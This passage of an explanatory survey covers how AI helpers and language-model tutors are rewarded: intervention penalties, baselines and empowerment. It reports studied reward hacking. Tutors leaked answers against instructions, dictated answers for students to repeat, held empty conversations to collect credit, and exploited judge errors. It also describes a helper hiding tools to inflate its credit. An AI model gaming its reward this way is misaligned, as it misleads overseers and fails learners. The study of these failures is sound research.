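| Simpler helper, penalty from the start | 6.7% | 5.7% | 0.057 |
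| Random actions | 7.4% | 5.7% | 0.054 |

When the penalty applied from the start of training, the helper gave needed help half as often, and the simpler helper did no better than random actions. A fully trained helper that could tell which goals needed help should still give it, since needed help always earns 20. The helper probably learns to leave goals alone before it learns which ones need help. Early in training it finishes goals more or less by accident, and if the agent could have managed more than two thirds of them, finishing goals loses reward on average.

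When the penalty came late, it raised the necessity score from 0.455 to 0.498 and left the other results almost unchanged. In one example, an agent carried a potato to a microwave it couldn't open. The helper trained without the penalty opened the door and then switched the microwave off, while the helper trained with it opened the door and left the rest to the agent.

That is the intended change, but the figures support it only weakly. The late phase used a learning rate a hundred times smaller, which limited how much effect the penalty could have. The tests also left out the seven combinations of task and ability in which the agent could have finished alone, which are the cases where a helper can do the most needless work. The necessity score is also hard to interpret. The published formula averages the share of the helper's completed goals that needed help, counting failed tasks as zero,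 so the score can't exceed the share of tasks completed. But the main version has a score of 0.498 and a completion share of 0.483, so the researchers must have calculated the score in some other way.

Outside a simulator, the helper first has to find out what a person can do. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) observes how assistance changes each student driver's driving and uses the result to choose which skill to coach. This avoids assuming a general model of how students learn, but the helper has to give some help to find out whether the student needs it.

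### Helping without a penalty per act

In 2024, McMahan, Peng and colleagues argued in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* that a designer shouldn't penalise all intervention, because intervention is not bad in itself. Their copilot has no penalty λ. It replaces the pilot's action only if its own action is better for every goal the pilot might have.

To decide this, the researchers trained an expert that knows the goal and used its action values to compare the two actions under each possible goal. The copilot gets +1 for each goal under which its action is better and −1 for each under which it is worse. It intervenes only if the average is exactly 1. In their version of Lunar Lander, the landing zone can be in nine places. If the copilot's action is better for eight of them and worse for one, the average is about 0.78 and it does not intervene. The penalty rule would weigh the likely gain against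 λ, so it might intervene there. The goal-independent rule will override the pilot for even a tiny improvement if the copilot's action is better for all nine goals.

The simulated pilots landed successfully in these percentages of episodes:

| | Expert pilot | Pilot with random errors | Pilot that repeats actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 100 | 21 | 61 |
| Copilot trained with a penalty per intervention | 100 | 58 | 76 |
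| Intervenes only if better for every goal | 99 | 83 | 96 |

Both copilots in the table use the same type of neural network. The comparison includes only one penalised copilot, and a different λ might have narrowed the gap. Eight people also played the game, with and without a copilot that had learned to imitate the expert. They landed successfully in 14.0 per cent of attempts when flying alone, in 68.2 per cent when the copilot controlled every step, and in 91.7 per cent when it intervened only under the rule. When the copilot controlled every step, the craft was still in the air when time ran out in 13.8 per cent of attempts. Players rated their autonomy under the rule about as high as when they flew alone.

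The rule protects a pilot's choice between goals but doesn't account for the learning a pilot loses when the helper intervenes. A beginner whose every action is worse for every goal would lose control to the helper at every step. The rule may also miss some dangers, because its action values assume that the expert flies the craft from the next step onwards. A risky move that the expert could recover from therefore looks acceptable even when the actual pilot couldn't recover from it.

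A helper can leave every action to the assisted agent by only giving advice. De Peuter and Kaski, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, modelled an agent that picks an action, hears a suggestion, and switches with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much better the suggestion looks to the agent and β is how sharply it discriminates. If βΔ is 2, the agent switches 88 per cent of the time. If it is −2, the agent still switches 12 per cent of the time.

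In one simulation, an agent that tended to overestimate or underestimate demand managed the stock of three products for 50 steps. It earned 123.7 alone and 185.5 with advice. The best method that had the assistant take over the decisions earned 165.6, and an assistant that could both advise and act earned 175.0. An assistant that knew the agent's true reward and made every decision would have earned 187.6, only 2.1 more than advice. But advice required the agent to make all 50 decisions itself. When the agent could make only a few, letting the assistant decide worked better.

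Being able to refuse advice protects an agent only from advice it can recognise as bad. De Peuter and Kaski warn that a biased agent may follow bad advice, and that an assistant with an accurate model of those biases could exploit them. In their simulations, the assistant's model of how the agent decides had the correct form, which would be unlikely with a person. The assistant also made a suggestion at every step, so a penalty on interruptions would have reached its maximum, while a penalty on overrides would have stayed at zero.

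### Whose interventions count?

Newer work on training robots shows how much the figures depend on whose interventions the designer counts. In *UniIntervene* (2026), the assisted agent is a robot's policy that is still learning, and people step in when it gets stuck. The objective subtracts λ for each step on which a person intervenes, so λ represents human labour rather than the robot's loss of practice. A trained module decides when to intervene, waiting for a sustained lack of progress, and supplies the corrections itself.

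Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), reports 89.67 per cent average success on five tasks, with people intervening only 0.77 per cent of the time. The learning policy didn't necessarily do the rest. On one task, moving a ring, it had only 35.78 per cent of the control at first, and automatic correction methods had the remainder. During training, the policy's share rose to 90.51 per cent, and its success when tested alone rose from zero to 88.33 per cent. The separate test matters because a helper can also increase the policy's share of control by withholding useful help. With a robot, the designer can run that test as often as necessary.

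*Res-HIL* (2026) penalizes the assisted policy for the steps just before a person intervenes, with the largest penalty on the last step. This discourages the policy from getting into situations that need help, the opposite of the incentive to wait for a helper. Only the first K interventions in an episode bring a penalty, which keeps the penalties from outweighing the task reward. The same limit would be risky for a helper. If only its first act were penalized, a five-act takeover would lose no more reward than a single hint, and again no λ would select hinting in the three-policy example.

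### What should the helper's success be compared with?

A designer could reward the helper only for the difference it makes, which is success with help minus success without it, instead of penalising its acts. This requires a baseline of what would happen without the help, and the helper may be able to change that baseline.

Suppose the designer estimates the agent's unaided chance of success just before the helper starts on the task. A helper that hides the agent's tools before the estimate can cut this chance from 0.60 to 0.20. If it then raises the chance to 0.80, its credit is 0.60 instead of 0.20. The table extends the example, assuming that the helper can fully undo the damage.

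| What the helper does | Final success | Credit if the baseline is measured just before the help | Credit if the baseline is fixed at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives hints | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Takes over | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Hides the tools, then returns them | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Hides the tools, then gives hints | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Hides the tools, then takes over | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

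When the helper can move the baseline, it earns more by hiding the tools and returning them than by an honest takeover, even though the agent ends up exactly where it started. Fixing the baseline before the helper can act removes that incentive. But a fixed baseline subtracts the same constant from every policy's reward, so the order of the policies doesn't change and takeover still ranks first.

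The difference reward, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed for teams of agents around 2000, has the same strength and limit. Each agent receives the team's total reward minus the total the team would have earned if that agent had taken a default action. The subtracted part doesn't depend on what the agent did, so the agent can raise its reward only by raising the total. Suppose three helpers each send four people a minute into the corridor that jams above ten, and a jammed corridor lets only six through. Removing any one helper would let eight through, so each helper receives 6 − 8 = −2 and learns to send fewer people. If each received only the shared reward of 6, none could tell that it was contributing to the jam. But if the total counts only successes, the difference reward doesn't measure who did the work or what the assisted agent can do later.

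*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for incentives like the one to hide the tools. In the paper, agents earn an auxiliary reward, on top of the task reward, for keeping possible future tasks achievable. An auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive if, without the task reward, some policy earns more of it than the baseline policy, which is typically to do nothing.

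The helper's credit is the sum of a task reward, which is final success, and an auxiliary reward, which is the negative of the unaided chance of success. With the movable baseline, doing nothing earns an auxiliary reward of −0.60 and hiding the tools earns −0.20, so there is an interference incentive. With the fixed baseline, every policy earns −0.60, so there is no such incentive. A penalty per intervention doesn't create one either, because no policy incurs a smaller penalty than doing nothing.

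In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. An agent with an auxiliary reward for future tasks took a longer route to its goal to remove the dish, because no later task could involve the sushi once it was eaten. When the reward covered only tasks that would still have been possible under the baseline policy, the agent left the dish alone. With an approximate, learned version of the reward, interference fell from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the baseline removes the incentive to interfere in environments without randomness.

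The baseline's starting point also matters. One method resets the baseline at each step to what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. Krakovna and colleagues show how this fails with an agent that opens its front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. They recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode, when the vase is safe.

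A long-serving helper could benefit from the same mistake without hiding anything. In the three-policy example, an agent's later unaided success is 0.62 if the helper does nothing and 0.50 after a takeover. If the designer measures the baseline again before the next task, a second takeover earns 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, compared with 0.95 − 0.62 = 0.33 if the agent had kept its ability. The helper earns the extra 0.12 because its first takeover made the agent more dependent.

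A baseline can discourage takeover if the designer applies it to the agent's later ability instead of its present success. Krakovna and colleagues' method penalises losses relative to the baseline without rewarding gains. A comparable penalty for a helper would multiply any fall in later unaided success below 0.62 by a weight. Takeover causes a fall of 0.12 and hinting causes none, so hinting scores higher once the weight passes 1.25. Measuring the fall requires the same slow tests of unaided ability as before and, for people, a comparison group without the helper.

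The penalty also needs a definition of doing nothing, which Krakovna and colleagues leave to the designer. For a robot that might open a door, doing nothing means leaving the door shut. For a robot already holding up a patient's arm, it could mean letting go, keeping still or lowering the arm gently, and each gives a different baseline.

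## What happens when a language-model tutor is rewarded for its student's success?

In tutoring, takeover usually means telling the student the answer, which is easier to recognise than takeover of a shared steering task. Testing what the student can do alone is also quicker in simulation, because a language model playing the student can attempt the same test many times from the same starting point. One message can contain the whole answer, so instead of counting messages, researchers base the penalty on the judgment of another language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the tutor gave too much away.

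### A tutor rewarded for correct answers

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor with a success reward and a penalty of this kind. The tutor started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. The student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which stayed fixed throughout training. The collection had 10,000 problems for training and 500 for testing, each with a single numerical answer. The student was weaker at maths, solving about 25 per cent of the problems on its own, compared with 66 per cent for the untrained tutor.

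Half of the conversations began with the student's attempt and half with a message from the tutor. After at most 16 turns, the student wrote eight fresh solutions to the same problem with the conversation still in view. The share of correct solutions is the solve rate, S. A judge model then read the conversation under two sets of instructions, twice each. One set asked whether the tutor had revealed too much, and the other asked about tone, length and who did most of the talking. Apart from small adjustments for format and length, the reward was

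reward = S if every verdict was "accept", and S − λ otherwise

A different model measured leakage in the final tests. The teaching score below comes from another model, trained to rate tutors' replies. Higher scores are better.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
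| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |

The tutor's instructions told it never to reveal the answer. It broke this rule in 29 per cent of conversations before training, and in 90 per cent after training on the solve rate alone. In one example, it used its opening message to work through every case of an equation and state the final sum. Tutors with a low penalty also gave away parts of the answer, for example by asking "2+3=?", which left the student only the last addition.

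A small penalty removed most of the leakage. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 reduced leakage by 64 points and lowered the rise in solve rate by 5 points. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced leakage by another 20 points but lowered the rise by 10. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe these results as a Pareto frontier, a set of options in which any gain on one measure brings a loss on another. The tutor trained at λ = 1.0 isn't on that frontier, because the tutor trained at 0.75 did better on all three measures. The researchers warn that simulated conversations add variance and can make training unstable, so a slightly larger λ may not produce slightly less leakage.

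Leaks persisted even at λ = 1 and above, probably because the judge missed some of them. S can't exceed 1, so at these values a rejected conversation can't earn more than zero, and a tutor whose leaks were always caught would have no reason to leak. If the judge rejects a share q of leaking conversations and a share f of the others, leaking raises the expected penalty by only λ(q − f). With q = 0.7 and f = 0.2, a λ of 1.5 deters leaking only as much as a λ of 0.75 would if the judge made no errors.

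The training method could also have weakened the penalty. It compares eight conversations about the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If the judge rejects all eight, every reward falls by the same λ, so the penalty doesn't affect the comparison and training reinforces whichever leak produced the most correct answers.

A tutor can also teach something false without leaking the answer. The paper presents one conversation, from the tutor trained at λ = 0.75, as an example of good guidance. In it, a student who wants to square 81 presses the square-root key by mistake and gets 9. The tutor leads the student to the answer 81 and congratulates them on working it out, but the correct answer is 6,561. Neither set of judging instructions included a check of the mathematics. During training, the solve rate would have penalised such a conversation, but the judge could have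 accepted it.

### Testing the student on a different problem

Copying an answer counted as success because the student retook the same problem with the conversation in view. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) instead tests the student on a different problem from the one the tutor teaches. It uses 8,671 pairs of problems that need the same method but have different numbers or a different story. For example, one problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and its partner asks the same about 34,034. During the test, the student sees its own messages from the conversation, but only the word "(hidden)" in place of each tutor message.

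The reward starts from the normalised learning gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. If the student solves a share p of its attempts before the conversation and a share q after it,

gain = (q − p) / (1 − p) if q is above p, and q − p otherwise

The researchers measure p before the conversation, so the tutor can't lower it. They multiply a positive gain by an efficiency factor, which falls below 1 when the tutor is long-winded. Each message has a budget of 150 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A message of t tokens has a weight of 1 within the budget and 1 / (1 + ((t − 150)/150)²) above it. The factor is the average weight per token, multiplied by a similar average for the tutor's private reasoning, which has a budget of 512 tokens per message.

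Finally, a judge model applies two pass-or-fail tests, called gates, each decided by a majority of three votes. One checks that everything the tutor says is correct, and the other checks that the tutor doesn't give away the solution. A conversation that fails either gate gets −0.2, whatever the gain.

For example, suppose the student solves the problem in 4 of 16 attempts before the conversation and 10 of 16 afterwards. Then p is 0.25, q is 0.625 and the gain is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5. Suppose also that the tutor sends messages of 100, 100 and 300 tokens and keeps its reasoning within budget. The long message has a weight of 0.5, so the efficiency factor is (100 + 100 + 150) / 500 = 0.7 and the reward is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If the tutor handed over the solution, the reward would be −0.2. If the student's success rate didn't change and the conversation passed both gates, the reward would be 0.

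Macina and colleagues trained tutors of four sizes, from 4 to 27 billion parameters, with identical settings. Training raised the student's gain with the largest tutor from 0.22 to 0.29, and that tutor gave away the solution in 9 per cent of conversations both before and after training. The 14-billion-parameter tutor gave away the solution in 98 per cent of conversations before training and 32 per cent after, and the two smallest ended at 31 and 25 per cent.

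The researchers also had each tutor continue recorded conversations led by human teachers, and used a scoring model to compare its replies with the teacher's. In one collection of conversations, the smallest tutor's reply scored higher than the teacher's 78 per cent of the time, up from 30 per cent before training, and the largest tutor's did so 89 per cent of the time, up from 82. In another collection, from an online learning platform, the largest tutor's rate fell from 84 to 82 per cent.

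More detailed instructions also reduced over-helping. A separate benchmark measures how well a tutor avoids it, with 1 as the best score. With plain instructions, the largest trained tutor scored 0.76 and Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, scored 0.67. When the instructions spelled out the benchmark's criteria, the trained tutor scored 0.86 and Claude scored 0.97.

### A learning gain that doesn't discourage telling

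To find out what each part of the reward contributed, the researchers retrained the smallest tutor with one part missing at a time:

| Reward | Learning gain | Solution handed over | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's messages left visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Test on the tutored problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

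The preference column uses the first collection of recorded conversations. The 13 per cent figure is unreliable because 27 per cent of that tutor's messages reached the student empty and 40 per cent of its conversations were cut short. The experiment also used only one training run for each version.

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution twice as often, yet the student's learning gain hardly changed. The new test no longer rewarded the tutor for giving the solution, but it didn't reward holding back either, so a model that already tends to give answers can keep doing so. Macina and colleagues conclude that a learning-gain reward doesn't by itself distinguish teaching from giving answers.

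During development, some tutors also exploited the new test. Some stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so the answer remained in the student's own messages even when the tutor's words were hidden. Others held conversations with no content and were rewarded for improvement the student made unaided. The correctness gate therefore also rejects dictated answers and conversations with no attempt to teach.

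The baseline for unaided improvement is weak because the student takes the first test without preparation, but by the second it has written several messages about a similar problem. Two older tutors that gave away the solution in 83 and 93 per cent of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, nearly half of the best tutor's 0.29. Comparing the tutored student with one that had worked through the first problem alone would better isolate the tutor's contribution.

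Training also changed how the largest tutor taught in ways that weren't specified in the reward. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9 to 22 per cent of its teaching moves, and guiding questions rose from 23 to 41 per cent. But the tutor stopped asking students to work independently, which suggests that a tutor can learn to withhold answers without learning to prepare students to work without it. The benefits of withdrawing support appear over several problems, and each training conversation covered only one.

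### What does a gate do that a weighted penalty doesn't?

With a weighted penalty, a large enough gain in the student's success can outweigh the penalty for a leak. At λ = 0.75, a leak that raises the solve rate by 0.8 increases the tutor's reward even if the judge is certain to reject it. Under the gates, a conversation that the judge rejects gets a reward of −0.2 however much the student gained.

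Gates also change what the tutor learns from its failures. With a weighted penalty, a rejected conversation still gets a higher reward if the student solves more, so training can keep making leaks more effective. Gates give all rejected conversations the same reward, so training doesn't reinforce one over another.

The earlier experiment included a gated version, in which any rejection replaced the whole reward with −λ. At λ = 1, the gate cut leakage from 18.4 to 5.3 per cent, but it also cut the improvement in solve rate from 24.7 to 12.6 points. The weighted penalty at λ = 1.5 leaked about as rarely, and solve rate still improved by 21.2 points. So a gate isn't always better. When the test rewards copying, gating out leaks removes much of the measured success. Macina and colleagues could use one setting for all four sizes of tutor probably because their test already gave tutors nothing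 to gain from telling.

A gate also depends on how reliably its judge detects handovers. Suppose a student is so stuck that hints produce no gain, while handing over the solution produces a gain of 0.5. If the judge misses a share m of handovers, handing over earns 0.5m − 0.2(1 − m) on average, ignoring the efficiency factor. Once m passes about 0.29, this is above zero, and the tutor would earn more by handing over the solution than by giving hints. The incentive to do so would be strongest with the weakest students.

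### Scoring many criteria at once

In a third project, *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the reward comes from a judge model that scores each conversation on eight criteria: accuracy, avoiding leaks, completeness, manageable explanations, guiding questions, prompting reflection, adapting to the student, and emotional support. An unfinished conversation scores zero on all eight. The reward includes no test of the student, so the student's success affects it only through the judge's opinion of whether the tutor brought the student to the right answer.

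The researchers round each score to one of five levels. For each criterion, they then calculate how many standard deviations each conversation is above or below the average of eight conversations about the same problem, and they average these figures over the criteria. This gives each criterion a comparable influence on training. If they added up the raw scores instead, the criteria that vary most would dominate.

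This still allows a high score on one criterion to make up for a low score on another. Suppose four of the eight conversations avoid leaks and score 0.9 on that criterion, while the other four leak and score 0.1. The four that leak are slightly warmer, scoring 0.9 for emotional support against 0.7, and all other scores are equal. Each conversation is then one standard deviation above average on one criterion and one below on the other, so all eight tie, even though the two groups differ by 0.8 on leakage and only 0.2 on emotional support.

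Even so, the trained tutor leaked less. An outside model scored it 76.5 out of 100 for avoiding leaks, up from 41.1 before training, and 84.2 on average across the eight criteria, up from 69.1. Experienced teachers compared conversations without knowing which tutor had produced them, and preferred the trained tutor to its untrained version 66 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. They preferred it to the general-purpose models GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash only 43 and 41 per cent of the time.

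Rewarding good teaching style also made the tutor do too much in another way, by prolonging conversations. During an early version of the training, the average conversation grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, presumably because longer conversations have room for more questions and reflection. A penalty for extra turns brought the final tutor's average down to 6.9 rounds.

### Explanations the student could follow

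Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, rewarded a teacher model for explanations without using a judge of teaching quality. The teacher receives a problem together with its solution and writes the reasoning that connects them. A student model then reads the problem and the explanation, and the researchers calculate how probable the correct solution has become for it. This probability alone would be a poor reward, because the teacher could raise it by repeating the solution. They therefore subtract a second term:

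reward = how probable the solution is for the student − λ × how unnatural the explanation is for the student

The first quantity is mainly the average log probability of the solution's tokens. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. At each token of the explanation, it compares the predictions of the teacher, which is given the solution, with those of the student, which is given only the problem and the explanation so far.

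Suppose there are two possible next words, and the teacher gives one of them a probability of 0.9 because it has seen the solution. If the student gives that word 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. If the student gives it 0.01, the divergence is 3.82. A step that makes sense only to someone who knows the answer therefore gets about ten times the penalty. Both terms also put a small weight on the worst token, because averaging over a long explanation would dilute the penalty for one incomprehensible step.

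Here λ, which the researchers set at 3, is the weight on a penalty for help that the student couldn't have followed from what it already knew, regardless of the amount of help. No judge has to decide what counts as a leak, but the calculation needs the student's exact probabilities, which nobody can get from a human student.

The researchers then trained new students on the explanations and tested them alone on other problems. After training on about 17,000 explanations from a teacher with 7 billion parameters, a student of the same size averaged 49.5 per cent on three tests of maths and science. It averaged 46.6 per cent when trained instead on edited explanations from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, and 39.2 per cent with no such training. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 73.2 per cent with the teacher's explanations and 71.5 per cent with DeepSeek-R1's.

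Cetin and colleagues also checked the reward against what students learned. They had the teacher write 16 explanations of each problem before its reinforcement learning began, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank. Reward rank and student performance correlated at 0.89. This is direct evidence that the proxy tracked later unaided success, but only for explanations written before the teacher was trained on the reward. When the reward's terms were badly balanced, training produced repetitive and overlong explanations.

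### Do simulated students learn as people do?

The students that read these explanations changed permanently, but in the tutoring experiments with learning tests the student was frozen, so "learning" meant only that the text of the conversation changed what it wrote next. A frozen student can't lose a skill through lack of practice or come to expect future help, so the tutor's training includes no cases of making someone dependent. Macina and colleagues based their design on research in which people learn more from what they work out than from what they are told, but their student gained about as much when the tutor handed over the solution as when it didn't. This may also be because the student was frozen.

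Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real ones, using about 1,900 online chats between human tutors and middle-school pupils. They gave a language model the start of a chat, had it write the pupil's next message, and compared this with the pupil's actual message. In one version, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nearly the same instructions as the student in the 2025 tutor experiment. Its message did the same kind of thing as the pupil's (answering a question, for example) 50 per cent of the time. Its answer matched the pupil's in being right or wrong 59 per cent of the time. When the pupil had made a mistake, it made the same mistake 2 per cent of the time.

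Training a small model on real chats raised the match in kind to about 67 per cent, but the match in mistakes to only 5 to 8 per cent. Matching mistakes is a strict test, since a real pupil might not make the same mistake twice either. But diagnosing mistakes is a large part of tutoring, and a tutor trained on mistakes that real pupils don't make may learn to look for the wrong things.

Macina and colleagues partly avoid this problem by not asking their student to act confused, so its mistakes are real failures of a weak model. They acknowledge that it lacks the working memory, emotions and misconceptions of a human learner. Chang and colleagues instead built a simulator that keeps a record of what the student has mastered. Experts comparing its messages with real pupils' messages picked the real one 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. This suggests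 that the messages look fairly natural, but not that they match what a particular pupil would have said. Their tutor also improved with two other simulated students, which makes it less likely that it had only learned the quirks of one.

### The judge is a proxy too

The share of conversations with a leak depends heavily on how a leak is defined. Under the 2025 judge, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaked in 29 per cent of conversations. In the tests in *The Assistance Dilemma*, the same model handed over the solution in 93 per cent, and a tutor trained with the 2025 method did so in 83 per cent. The instructions to the tutor also differed, so the judge doesn't account for the whole gap. But the newer training rules are strict. They count naming the key method before the student has tried anything as a handover, so the same behaviour could pass the older judge and fail the newer one.

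Scores for teaching quality are even less reliable. Chang and colleagues had two teachers compare 300 pairs of conversations, then tested various scoring models against the teachers' choices. Their own model matched the teachers on 82 per cent of pairs, from 69 per cent of close ones to 94 per cent of clear ones. The scoring model from MathTutorBench, a benchmark for tutors, matched them on 51 per cent, about the same as guessing. This model appears to have produced the 2025 teaching scores and the comparisons with human teachers in *The Assistance Dilemma*. It was built to rate single replies, so testing it on whole conversations may be unfair, but the result is a reason to trust those figures less than the measured changes in leakage.

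All three tutoring projects used a different judge for the final tests, which guards against a tutor that has learned to exploit one judge's errors. The protection is weaker when the judges are related. Chang and colleagues, for example, trained their judge on labels from one version of Google's Gemini and used a later version as the outside evaluator.

None of these projects reports a trial with real students. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues state that they haven't validated their method with any, Macina and colleagues treat transfer to human learners as a separate question, and Chang and colleagues leave long-term learning gains to future work. The teachers who preferred the PEARL tutor were reading its conversations with simulated students. A direct trial would randomly assign pupils to a tutor trained with no penalty or one trained at λ = 1.5, then test both groups without help a week later.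 If the simulations are accurate, pupils with the unpenalised tutor should get more answers right during the lesson, but they give no basis for predicting which group would do better a week later.

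## Can a helper be rewarded for widening the other agent's options?

A designer can also reward the helper for what the assisted agent could do, regardless of what it achieves. Suppose heavy boxes block a corridor. A robot could carry a person past them, or it could move the boxes and let the person walk. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show how unclear the boundary is between assisting with a task and doing it for someone. A reward for reaching the far end is the same either way, but a reward for options favours moving the boxes, because the person can then also stop halfway or turn back.

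A helper rewarded for widening the other agent's options doesn't need to be given that agent's goal or a success detector, even during training. The reward also discourages the helper from taking over, without a penalty for each action, because a person being carried by a robot, for example, has little influence over where they go.

### Influence measured in bits

The usual measure of options is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the mutual information between an agent's action A and a later state S′:

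I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely outcomes. H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state before we know the agent's action, and H(S′ | A) is what remains once we know it. For an agent that chooses equally often among four actions:

| What the four actions do | H(S′) | H(S′ given A) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
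| Each leads to a different state | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Two lead to one state, two to another | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| All lead to the same state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each leads to one of four states at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |

The last row is like a lift with faulty buttons. The passenger may end up on any of four floors, but the choice of button doesn't affect which one.

A new route adds to empowerment only if the agent can use it and it leads somewhere new. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors for a person. One door is too small for the person to fit through, and two others lead to the same place, so the robot needs to open only two.

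Over several steps, A is a sequence of actions. Two moves from the middle of an open grid can end in nine different cells, which gives log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Two moves from a corner, where moving into a wall leaves the agent in place, can end in six, which gives about 2.6 bits.

Klyubin and colleagues took the maximum over all the ways an agent could choose its actions. A later version, effective empowerment, uses the way the agent actually chooses them. If an agent in the first row takes one action 85 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent, it has 2 bits by the original definition but only 0.85 bits of effective empowerment. An agent that always takes the same action has zero effective empowerment, even though all four actions remain available.

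### Three ways to estimate another agent's options

Researchers had already proposed machines that protect human empowerment before anyone trained an assistant this way. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), Salge and Polani suggested in 2017 replacing Asimov's laws of robotics with three rules based on empowerment, one of which keeps the human's empowerment high. Du and colleagues turned the idea into a reward:

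reward = ordinary reward + c × empowerment of the assisted agent

The first test used a grid where four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person and only the helper could move them. With a helper rewarded for widening the person's options, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials and took 4.8 steps on average. A second helper inferred the goal from a list of two possibilities. When the list included the true goal, the person again always succeeded and needed only 2.6 steps on average. When it didn't, the success rate fell to 55 per cent. The second helper sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the helper no further evidence about the goal.

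Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander with a copilot. Empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied. When they added this measure to the copilot's reward, players landed successfully in 33 per cent of attempts, compared with 17 per cent without it. The copilot had learned to slow and steady the craft. Players also rated their control higher, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of survey questions.

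Both copilots also received a reward for landing at the goal, so the experiment tested rewarding options alongside success, not in place of it. The spread of final positions is a rough measure of influence, because random gusts would increase it too.

Franzmeyer and colleagues measured options without simulating the environment or observing the assisted agent's actions. Their simplest measure counts the states that the agent can reach within n steps. Another uses the entropy of the agent's later state, which equals the agent's influence over that state when actions have predictable results. But with the faulty lift, the entropy is 2 bits and the influence is zero.

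In larger games, they rewarded the helper for the entropy of the assisted agent's next action. In one game, where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the assisted agent earned about as much reward with this helper as with one trained on a copy of the agent's reward. The entropy was also higher when the assisted agent was doing well. It was 55 per cent of its maximum with a cooperative partner and 19 per cent with a partner that moved at random. But the next action of an agent that doesn't know what to do also has high entropy, so in other settings a helper might raise this reward by confusing the agent.

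*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) estimates effective empowerment with two learned predictors of later states, only one of which receives the person's present action. The helper's reward is the difference in how well they predict what happens. If the predictor that receives the action gives the actual later state four times the probability that the other gives it, the reward for that step is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

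They tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. A program trained to imitate players took the person's part. The scores in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Method of Du and colleagues | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
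| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method beat a random helper by 21 to 40 per cent. The other two methods are a weak comparison, since neither clearly beat the random helper in two of the kitchens and both did much worse in the third. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the trained helper waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was already nearly full. It supported the person's choice, even though finishing the other pot might have produced a dish sooner.

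Myers and colleagues also proved that, if the helper looks far enough ahead, the square root of the person's effective empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees some minimum average reward, but that minimum can rise without the reward itself rising. The proof also assumes that every state is reachable and that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. In a building with a hundred rooms, the average would give a broom cupboard the same weight as the person's own office.

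### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Most of these experiments used grids and games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that contains one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

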